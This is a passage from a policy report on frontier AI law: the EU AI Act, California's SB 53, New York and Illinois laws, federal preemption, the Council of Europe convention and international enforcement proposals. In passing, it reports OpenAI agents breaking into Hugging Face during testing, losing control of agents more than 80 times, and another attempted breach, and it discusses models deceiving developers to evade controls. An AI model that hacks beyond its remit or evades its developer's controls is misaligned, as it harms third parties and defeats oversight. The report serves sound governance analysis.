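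The omnibus did not postpone the duties on frontier models, and it added a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Still, its delay of other duties shows that lawmakers can postpone a binding rule before it applies. A job applicant rejected by faulty software in 2027 will lack protections that lawmakers had promised for 2026. Frontier developers may also conclude that lobbying for a later date is worth the effort.

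Virkkunen said in October that the EU has enough tools to deal with AI systems that escape control. On paper this is largely true, apart from the uncertainty about internal models. The Commission has yet to show that it can use the more demanding tools.

### Developers outside the Union

The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based and whether or not it charges for the model, as the European Commission explains in its guidelines. A developer in California or Hangzhou with European users therefore has the same duties as Mistral in Paris. It must also appoint a representative in the Union as a contact for the AI Office, according to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024).

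A company can avoid the Act by staying out of the EU, but it gives up one of the world's largest markets. It also cannot easily sell there through another firm. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU and another firm builds the model into a product for the EU market anyway, the second firm takes on the developer's duties.

The EU has more influence over developers that have more to lose in Europe. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have customers and offices there, so a fine or a ban would hurt them. A small foreign developer that posts its model online for anyone to download may have neither. The Commission could order it to recall the model, but copies already downloaded would keep working, and a fine would be difficult to collect.

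## Frontier AI laws in American states

California turned the main promise from Seoul, to publish safety frameworks, into law far faster than the European Union wrote the AI Act. State Senator Scott Wiener added the requirement to his Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 9 July 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

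In 2024 the legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) recounts. It would have required shutdown switches and safety testing before release. Newsom then convened a group of experts, who recommended what they called "trust, but verify". According to *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Senator Scott Wiener drew on their advice in his later bill, which required companies to disclose their safety practices instead of telling them which ones to adopt.

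California had no obligation to implement the Seoul text. But by 2025 most of the leading developers had published a safety framework, partly because of the Seoul deadline, so the state's legislators could require one without asking those companies to do much more.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, though it would have preferred federal rules, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. OpenAI's position is less clear. SlashGear's *How California Leads The Way Requiring AI Companies To Follow Safety* reports that OpenAI and Meta initially lobbied against the bill. OpenAI's strategy chief denied opposing it and said the company had only suggested ways to harmonise it with other standards. A lawyer at Encode, a group that helped draft the bill, alleged that OpenAI had asked Newsom to exempt companies that work with the federal government on evaluations (The Decoder's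 *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*). The strategy chief and the lawyer could both be right, since a company might well describe such an exemption as harmonisation.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 addresses "catastrophic risk", which the California State Assembly analysis describes as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Discrimination by a hiring tool would not count, no matter how many people it affected.

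Every developer above the computing threshold must publish a report on matters such as a new frontier model's intended uses by the time it releases the model. Large developers (annual revenue above $500 million) must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report and explain how far outsiders were involved. They must also publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally. This last duty is valuable because it is unclear how far European law covers such models.

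Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Stolen model weights or a loss of control count only if someone is killed or injured. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

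OpenAI could therefore argue that it had no duty under SB 53 to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, since nobody was hurt and there is no sign of damage near $1 billion. The state might reply that OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to see whether agents would evade the company's controls. The state would still have to show that the incident revealed a higher risk of catastrophe.

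The whistleblower protection is narrow too. A developer may not punish an employee for reporting a catastrophic danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager, but this covers only employees whose job involves critical safety risks. An engineer on another team who found an alarming test result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. Large developers must also give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

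Only the Attorney General can enforce SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million per violation, though an employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the Attorney General will have to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and his own suspicions to find violations.

### What California kept from Seoul

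| Subject | Seoul commitments | SB 53 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework with risk thresholds | Promised | Required of large developers | Carried over |
| Role of outside evaluators | Explain "how, if at all," they take part | Explain it in the framework and in release reports | Carried over |
| Halting a model whose risks are too high | Promised | No such duty | Dropped |
| Helping users recognise AI-generated content | Promised as best practice | No such duty | Dropped |
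| Safety report for each new model | No fixed date | Due by the day of release | Added |
| Incident reports to a government | No fixed procedure | Required, with deadlines | Added |
| Protection for whistleblowers | None | Required | Added |
| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation | Added |

SB 53's requirement to publish a report at release would probably have settled the dispute over when Google should have reported on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The law exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, so a company might still call an early release experimental, but that claim would be hard to defend once anyone could use the model.

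California's law leaves out the Seoul stopping rule, so a developer can comply even if its framework contains no promise to stop. Newsom has since called for research into a "kill switch" for rogue AI agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. A switch would make it possible to stop a model, but someone would still have to decide when to use it.

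### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version came closer to the Seoul stopping rule, because it barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). She signed it in December on condition that legislators amend it. The amended law resembles California's and does not ban such releases. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

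| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | December 2025; amendments 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Computing threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Revenue of a "large" developer | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | Above $500 million |
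| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Mandatory outside audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who can seek the penalty | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

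New York has one institutional advantage over California. It is creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers, and the department can write detailed rules. If the definition of an incident proves too narrow, New York may be able to fix part of the problem without a new statute.

Law firms disagree about some of the Illinois dates. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) gives 2028 as the start date for incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wilson Sonsini (2026) and Latham & Watkins (2026) say that the law takes effect in 2027 and delays only certain duties, including audits. The table uses the dates from these two firms.

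In Illinois, an independent auditor must check each year whether a large developer is complying with its safety framework. The developer publishes a redacted summary and gives the full report to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. Under the White House accord of September 2026, auditors instead report to a committee of the company's own board. OpenAI supported the Illinois bill while industry trade groups opposed it, according to da Costa's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*.

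An Illinois audit could still reveal little about how dangerous an AI system is. If a developer promises in its framework to test for biological risks for one week, the auditor can confirm that it did so, but the company has no duty to test for longer. New York legislators want to go further with their proposed RAISE Act 2.0, which would require annual audits, require quarterly reports on research that AI systems carry out, and raise fines to as much as $3 million a day for repeat violations (PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*).

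### California's laws on auditors

California's 2026 laws on outside auditing, AB 1405 and SB 813, address how to tell whether an auditor is any good, a problem Illinois will soon face. Both laws grew out of bills from 2025.

The 2025 version of AB 1405 required anyone conducting an AI audit under a state law to enrol with a state agency first. The agency would publish a register of auditors and collect complaints about them. The bill also restricted auditors from taking jobs with companies they had recently audited, since an auditor who hopes to be hired has a reason to be lenient.

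SB 813 began as a plan for the state to license private bodies that would assess developers' safety practices. Certification was voluntary, but the original bill gave certified developers a defence in some lawsuits over harm caused by their models, which would be a strong incentive to get certified. However, if developers can choose among certifiers, those with the easiest standards may win the most business, and victims could lose compensation because of a poor inspection.

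Neither 2025 bill required frontier developers to commission an audit. The two approaches would work better together if companies had a duty like the one in Illinois and had to choose from a California register.

### Allegations of breach and the case against OpenAI

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 came six weeks after it took effect. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model treated as high-risk for cyberattacks, without the safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI disputed this, saying the framework required them only for high-risk models that could also act independently for long periods. Fortune (2026) reports that the group's founder called the possible violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing state law, but there is no public sign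 that it brought a case.

A court would have had to interpret a rule that OpenAI had written. The legislature could stop developers from benefiting from vague wording by requiring courts to read an ambiguous safety promise in the way that best protects the public.

On 16 November 2026 California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident and others. The company had told his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The reported claims rest on older state law, namely the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, not on SB 53's own penalty. SB 53 might still matter indirectly, since the Unfair Competition Law covers business practices that violate other statutes.

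Bonta probably has good reasons to rely on the older laws. Under them, he does not have to prove that 50 people were in danger, and he can challenge OpenAI's public statements about safety without showing that a particular customer relied on them. He can also ask a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models and to give up profits from unlawful conduct. The civil penalty is only $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $200,000 per defendant. It could also count misleading statements separately, which could make the total much larger.

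OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major developer had identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). It also denied stonewalling Bonta's office. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, said the case could produce a fuller account of what happened because OpenAI would have to hand over evidence (Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (2026)). A settlement could keep much of that evidence from becoming public.

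Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the attack. In New Mexico, the state university learned only from a newspaper article in September that an OpenAI system had tried to breach its digital library in May. The state's attorney general now wants developers to report a loss of control within 24 hours and to submit a risk assessment 30 days before they begin training a frontier model (KANW's *New Mexico attorney general and state lawmaker announce push* (2026)). SB 53 probably would not have helped the university, because nobody was injured and the reports it requires go to state officials, not to victims.

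### Whether states should regulate a global technology

The main objection to state laws is that a company cannot build a different frontier model for each state, so one legislature can set the rules for everyone. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, warned at a debate in December that states might define AI products differently and impose conflicting duties. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports his concern that smaller businesses would suffer most.

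This objection is weaker against the frontier laws than against state AI laws in general. California, New York and Illinois use the same thresholds, and their heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A developer can meet all three reporting deadlines by meeting the shortest one. Schruers's association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but that figure covers all kinds of state AI laws and depends on the association's assumptions about how quickly businesses would adopt AI.

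One argument against state regulation is that it can affect people who cannot vote out the officials responsible. For example, a lawsuit by California's Attorney General could change how OpenAI builds a model used in Ohio, but Ohio voters cannot remove him. State officials also lack the federal government's access to intelligence about foreign threats. If New Mexico required a risk assessment before training and another state set different conditions, developers could face conflicting requirements.

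States reply that Congress has not acted. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, said in the same debate that states can test different approaches and give Congress examples to follow. He accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, yet he plans to reintroduce his own bill on safety plans and incident reports. These positions are consistent if state laws are a temporary substitute for federal ones. American courts also give states considerable freedom to pass laws that affect businesses elsewhere. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs whose meat is sold in the state, although most of the affected farms were outside California.

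On balance, the states have the stronger case for now. A California law that makes companies disclose their safety practices may protect people in Ohio imperfectly, but a court that struck it down would not give Ohio's voters better protection.

### Federal attempts to displace state laws

Congress can preempt, or override, state laws by passing a statute that bars states from regulating a subject. Courts can also find a state law preempted because it conflicts with a federal one, for example when a company cannot obey both. A president cannot preempt state laws simply by announcing a policy.

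Congress has rejected the broadest proposals to preempt state AI laws. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. Later that year Republicans tried and failed to add preemption to the annual defence bill. In March 2026 they hoped to attach it to children's online safety legislation, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI*.

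Trump tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025, created a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. By May 2026 the task force existed, but the Commerce Department's review of state laws had stalled (National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*). In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the agency had no authority to do this (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

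Federal pressure may still influence states. The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's AI law, which covered decisions such as hiring and lending. Colorado replaced it with a weaker version in May 2026, before any court had ruled. But the state had already been reconsidering the law, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive.

In March the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, which would include the frontier laws. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a compromise. Their draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, but it would also have required large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months and exposed them to fines of $1 million per violation per day (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026)).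 This federal oversight would have been considerably stricter than SB 53.

The pair introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the state laws. In November, Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead, which would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one.

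If Congress required developers to report incidents within 72 hours, Trahan's plan would override California's 15-day deadline but keep a 24-hour deadline in New Mexico. A state law that required faster reports but weaker audits than the federal law would be harder to compare. Unless Congress told courts to compare each duty separately, they would have to decide which law was more protective overall. Industry would also get less of the uniformity it wants, since any state could still add stricter rules.

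As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no law displacing the three states' frontier laws. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They will need some Republican votes to reach the 60 that most Senate bills require, and considerably more to override a veto if Trump rejects a bill that leaves strict state laws in place. His White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" instead, Broadband Breakfast reports. Unless a court intervenes, New York's law and most of the Illinois law will take effect on 1 January 2027, before the new Congress meets.

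## Treaties and proposals for binding international rules

The first binding treaty on AI still had no starting date in late 2026, more than two years after governments began to sign it, while the frontier laws in New York and Illinois have fixed dates. Some politicians and researchers want to go further than the treaty, with international rules enforceable against a developer or the country where it is based.

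### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its members and other countries, including the United States, Canada and Japan, negotiated a Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The text, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), defines AI broadly enough to include frontier models but has no special rules for them.

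The convention is stricter with governments than with private companies. A government that joins must apply it to its own use of AI and to companies acting on its behalf. For other companies, the government only has to "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. It can either apply the convention's obligations to these companies or take other appropriate measures, as the European Commission (2025) explained when it proposed that the EU join.

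Governments have chosen different ways to handle private companies under the Council of Europe's AI convention. Norway will apply the convention's principles to them, while Ukraine will take other measures, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a Dutch government record in the Treaty Database. The EU will rely on the AI Act, so the convention probably adds little to what a developer selling in Europe already has to do.

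A government does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, though these must still comply with international law. The convention does not cover national defence. If an intelligence agency used a frontier model to look for weaknesses in foreign networks, its government could exempt that use from the convention.

The convention also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Anyone who wanted to apply the convention to a similar incident would have to argue that it threatened, for example, the privacy of the people whose data the agents could reach.

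According to Eunews, the convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members, and enters into force on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. On 23 October 2026 the Dutch record listed 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the EU, which the Council of Europe (2026) had announced in May. The EU's ratification counts towards the five, but the EU is not a Council of Europe member, so four more signatories must ratify, including at least three members. If they all did so on 15 January 2027, the convention would enter into force on 1 May. The United States has signed but not ratified, and China has not signed.

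Once the convention is in force, a person whose rights an AI system has violated should be able to complain to a national authority and get enough information to contest the decision. But governments have to provide only those remedies that their other international obligations already require and that fit their legal systems. Any compensation or fine would come from national law.

Governments must report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can make recommendations and help settle disputes amicably, but it cannot fine a country or restrict its trade.

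The European Court of Human Rights might give the AI convention some indirect force. The court hears complaints under a different treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, but Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the AI convention's principles could help to interpret human rights law. Someone suing a European government for failing to control a harmful AI system might therefore cite those principles. The court has no authority over the United States or China.

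Stoyanova compared the published drafts and found that the negotiators had weakened the protections, partly by regulating private companies only indirectly. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly later urged member states to apply the treaty fully to these companies, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* reported complaints that the treaty created loopholes.

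The text was kept general for reasons a preparatory committee had suggested in 2020: detailed rules might be premature or obstruct innovation, and states would be more willing to accept broad principles. Stoyanova thinks abstract obligations are not necessarily weaker. She may be right about what the law requires, but a breach of a duty to take "appropriate measures" is harder to prove than a missed deadline. Few governments have ratified the text so far, even with its general wording.

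### Three designs with stronger enforcement

Three proposals would add a cost for breaking the rules. They differ mainly in who looks for a breach and who suffers the consequences.

| Design | Who would find a breach | What it would cost | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of countries | Auditors from an international organisation | Lost trade in AI products and chips | The country and all its AI companies |
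| Conditions for entering middle powers' markets | Independent auditors and national regulators | Lost customers in those countries | The developer |
| International inspection agency | Its own inspectors | Sanctions that governments agree on | The country |

### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would check whether each country's laws and regulators met minimum safety standards. National regulators would still deal with the companies. Countries with leading developers might find this easier to accept than foreign inspectors, who could learn those developers' secrets.

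The proposal borrows from civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, sets safety standards and audits how governments supervise their airlines. It cannot ground an aircraft, but countries can act when its standards are not met. In 2021 American regulators concluded that Mexico's aviation authority did not meet them, and for more than two years Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States, even if the airline itself was safe.

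The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, uses a similar method against money laundering. Experts from other countries assess a country's laws and how well it enforces them. If they find serious gaps, the FATF can put the country on its "grey list" or, in the worst cases, its blacklist, which in 2025 contained Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. Banks elsewhere then examine transactions with a listed country more closely, or refuse them. In a 2021 paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces capital flows into a country by an average of 7.6 percent of its GDP. The FATF's recommendations are not a treaty, so no parliament had to ratify them before they could have this effect.

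To see how certification might work for AI, suppose a country has two frontier developers and a regulator that can request a safety test before a release but cannot require one. Under the international standards, the regulator must be able to require the test. The amounts and deadline below are invented.

1. Auditors examine the country's laws and report that its regulator cannot stop an untested release. They do not have to prove that either developer has released anything dangerous.
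2. The organisation gives the government a year to change the law.
3. The government does nothing, so the organisation withdraws the country's certificate.
4. Certified countries ban imports of the two developers' models and of goods made with them. If the country exports $50 billion of these a year and certified countries buy 60 percent, it could lose $30 billion in annual sales.
5. Certified countries also stop selling it specialised AI chips, which makes it harder for the developers to train their next models.
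6. The government passes the law, satisfies the auditors and gets the certificate back.

A certified country might prefer to keep buying, so Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification. A country that kept buying would risk losing its own certificate. Governments would have to cooperate to avoid imposing sanctions, rather than to impose them as is normally the case.

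The import ban could be very hard to apply. Customs officers can identify a shipment of chips, but they cannot tell from a car which AI model helped write its software. A narrower ban on the models themselves and on cloud services that use them would be more practical, though it would cost the country less. The country might also challenge the ban under World Trade Organization rules, which restrict import bans but allow exceptions for purposes such as protecting human life.

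Export controls can also backfire. After the United States restricted exports of satellite technology in the 1990s, its market share fell from 73 to 25 percent and China developed its own industry faster, according to CeSIA's *International Governance*. A chip ban might also encourage the excluded country to make its own chips.

A certification body might be reluctant to act against a powerful country. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, but over the next two years it did not put Russia on its blacklist or grey list, despite Ukraine's repeated requests. An AI organisation would face this problem from the start because so much frontier development takes place in two large countries. Its rules would also not cover models that governments build for military or intelligence use.

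Trager and colleagues recommended that a global summit set milestones for the new organisation, with agreement on its structure within six months. The organisation still does not exist three years after the Bletchley summit.

### Conditions for entering middle powers' markets

In an October 2026 commentary for Project Syndicate, Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr proposed that "middle powers" (countries with considerable economic or diplomatic influence, but less than the United States or China) jointly set safety conditions for access to their combined markets. To sell there, AI developers would have to test their models before release and submit to independent audits. PYMNTS summarises the commentary in *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026).

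The EU already makes market access depend on compliance with the AI Act. LaForge and Orr would add countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and South Africa, which together with the EU have about 2.3 billion people. If an auditor reported that a developer had skipped a test for biological weapons, regulators in all these countries could keep the model off the market without the consent of the American or Chinese government.

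Much depends on whether developers or member countries can better withstand the losses from a refusal. If an American developer rejected the audit and withdrew its newest model from every member country, it would lose revenue, but hospitals and software companies in those countries would lose a useful tool and might have to compete with American companies that still had it. One government might then offer an exemption in return for a new data centre. The members could reduce this pressure by applying the rule only to new models and letting customers keep the ones they already use.

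Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* argues that no middle power can match the United States or China across all the technology that AI needs. It supports collective action with modest aims, such as preserving choice and bargaining power. Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* urges safety advocates to shift their focus from global governance to countries' national interests.

These objections justify starting small, but not giving up on joint conditions. A government has more bargaining power over a foreign developer if several other governments make the same demand. Parts of the proposal would also be useful without a market ban. LaForge and Orr want members to share testing facilities and monitor incidents together, which would help countries that cannot afford their own version of Britain's AISI. They hope to have a common agenda ready for the next AI summit, in Geneva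 in June 2027.

### An agency with inspectors

The best-known proposal is an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. Sam Altman of OpenAI, quoted by CeSIA, suggested that the largest computing clusters, "maybe five in the world", should be open to the equivalent of weapons inspectors. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has also said that an equivalent of the IAEA might one day audit AI.

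Under a nuclear safeguards agreement, a government declares its material and facilities. Inspectors visit, compare the material with the records, and install seals and cameras to detect changes between visits. Under a similar agreement for AI, a government might declare its large data centres, and inspectors might check the number of chips, the records of training runs and the results of safety tests. Governments would need to give the inspectors a legal right of entry, probably through a treaty, and require companies to let them in.

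Finding a breach would not stop it. Trager and colleagues point out that the IAEA refers violations to the United Nations Security Council, which decides whether to act. The agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations in September 2005, and the council first imposed sanctions 15 months later. The United States and China each have a veto on the council, so if an AI agency followed the same procedure, either country could block sanctions against itself.

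Governments could avoid the veto by agreeing in advance that an adverse finding would trigger chip controls or the loss of a certificate. The agency would then combine its own inspectors with the trade penalties that Trager and colleagues propose. This would make the agency much more powerful, but it would also make it harder to persuade the United States and China to join.

### What governments had agreed by late 2026

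The largest group of governments to support such an institution signed a declaration that Finland and Norway launched at the United Nations on 21 September 2026. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and South Africa. PYMNTS reports that more than 30 leaders had signed by the end of October. The United States, China and Britain were not on the original list.

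The leaders asked companies to adopt safety protocols that included "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and evaluation by qualified outsiders. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked United Nations members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI capabilities crossed certain thresholds.

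The declaration does not make testing mandatory. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that it is not binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds. But it goes further than the Paris Call of November by naming the kind of institution the signatories wanted.

Five days later, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, made a more concrete proposal for a United Nations Framework Convention on AI Safeguards, according to Biometric Update. He pointed to the ITU as a model for setting technical standards and the IAEA for verification. He suggested starting with scientific cooperation on comparable tests and cross-border incident reporting, since countries do not trust one another.

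By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration asking the General Assembly to begin negotiations. Their organisation, Parliamentarians for Global Action, wants legislators to help shape and scrutinise any framework. It also argues that responsibility cannot rest only with the countries that build frontier models, because other countries use these models in public services but have no say in how companies develop or release them. Negotiators would still have to decide whether one country must accept another's safety tests, and whether an international body could enforce anything itself.

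**The United Nations' existing AI bodies** cannot do that. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss policy. The panel published its first thematic brief on the day of the Finnish and Norwegian launch. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the brief dealt with AI safety and the loss of human control. Secretary-General António Guterres invited experts from frontier developers to engage with the panel, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

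The panel has called the Hugging Face incident one of the clearest warnings so far of how people could lose control of AI. The panel's findings might persuade governments to negotiate, but it has no right to enter a data centre or demand a developer's test results. The General Assembly scheduled an informal meeting on responsible AI for 15 December 2026 to build support for the next Global Dialogue in May 2027.

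**The United States and China** have held direct talks on AI safety. Senior officials met on 20 September and promised further discussions, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Axios reported that after Donald Trump's summit with Xi Jinping that week, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. The Chinese government called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

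A channel like this could help if an AI agent from one country attacked a network in the other, because officials could explain that nobody had ordered the attack. It would not let either government inspect the other's developers. A private exchange also gives other countries no right to know what either side has learned.

The United States has been willing to sign multilateral texts on other aspects of AI. In November it joined the United Arab Emirates and eight other countries in the San Francisco Declaration, which The National describes as a commitment to protect sensitive technologies, critical infrastructure and supply chains for AI. This overlaps with safety because better security makes models harder to steal, but protecting AI technology from thieves and rivals does not establish when a developer's own model is too dangerous to release.

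### If the United States and China refuse

Without the United States and China, a treaty or Britain's proposed Manchester Compact would have little direct power over most frontier developers. Both governments may fear that a rival would use inspections to steal their secrets or slow them down while privately continuing its own AI development.

Supporters of binding rules reply that other countries can begin without the United States and China. Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a small group and admitting more members later, partly because a functioning group gives countries outside it a reason to negotiate. Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* argues that the task now falls to middle powers because the two superpowers have put their own interests ahead of cooperation.

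Starting without the superpowers should work best for models that companies want to sell abroad, and less well for models they use internally. A group of middle powers could try to reach internal models too, by requiring information about them before allowing a developer's public models onto the market. Similarly, US regulators inspect foreign medicine factories and can refuse imports from those that do not let them in. But a developer would give up much more by revealing how it builds its next model than by showing an auditor one that is ready for sale. This pressure would also not work on a purely military project, which would have no export market to lose.

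### Whether inspectors could detect cheating

A trained model is harder to track than the uranium that nuclear inspectors measure, because it is a set of files that someone can copy. An AI agency would therefore do better to track the chips needed for training. Trager and colleagues recommend exploring a registry in which every specialised chip has its own identification number.

Even a good registry would leave little room for error. Suppose a government has registered 100,000 chips, but inspectors can find only 92,000. If each missing chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, roughly what a leading chip from 2022 can manage during training, the 8,000 missing chips could together perform 3.2 × 10^18. They would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about 36 days and California's threshold of 10^26 in about a year. Newer chips would reach both thresholds sooner.

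CeSIA adds that efficiency gains could weaken controls based on computing power, because developers will need less of it to train an equally capable model. Inspectors would also have to know what the chips they found were being used for, since a data centre can use the same chips to answer customers' questions one month and train a new model the next.

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that rules can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier models in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Fist, Khan and colleagues call in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* for faster work on technology for verifying agreements between parties that distrust each other.

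Both positions seem reasonable, because some promises are easier to check than others. An auditor with access to a developer's staff and records can find out whether it ran a promised test. Proving that a country has no secret training project is far harder, and a treaty that limited training would depend on that proof. Governments could therefore agree on testing and incident reports now, while engineers work on ways to verify stricter limits.

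### Whether ratification takes too long

The Council of Europe's governments began work on a possible AI treaty in May 2019 and took more than five years to reach the signing ceremony. A global text could take at least as long. In December 2019, the UN General Assembly decided to negotiate a cybercrime convention, and it adopted the text in December 2024. If Singapore's proposed convention moved at the same speed after a resolution in early 2027, governments would adopt it in early 2032 and would still have to ratify it.

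Negotiators can save time by letting governments apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, and by putting the technical details in a part that is easier to change than the basic duties. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, governments can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered without ratifying each change. The protocol also restricts trade with countries that have not joined, so there is some precedent for the trade penalties that Trager and colleagues want.

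Governments can act even faster when the subject is narrow and an accident has just frightened them. After the Chernobyl nuclear disaster in April 1986, governments took only until September to adopt a convention on notifying other countries of nuclear accidents. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed it on the first day, and it entered into force in October, six months after the explosion.

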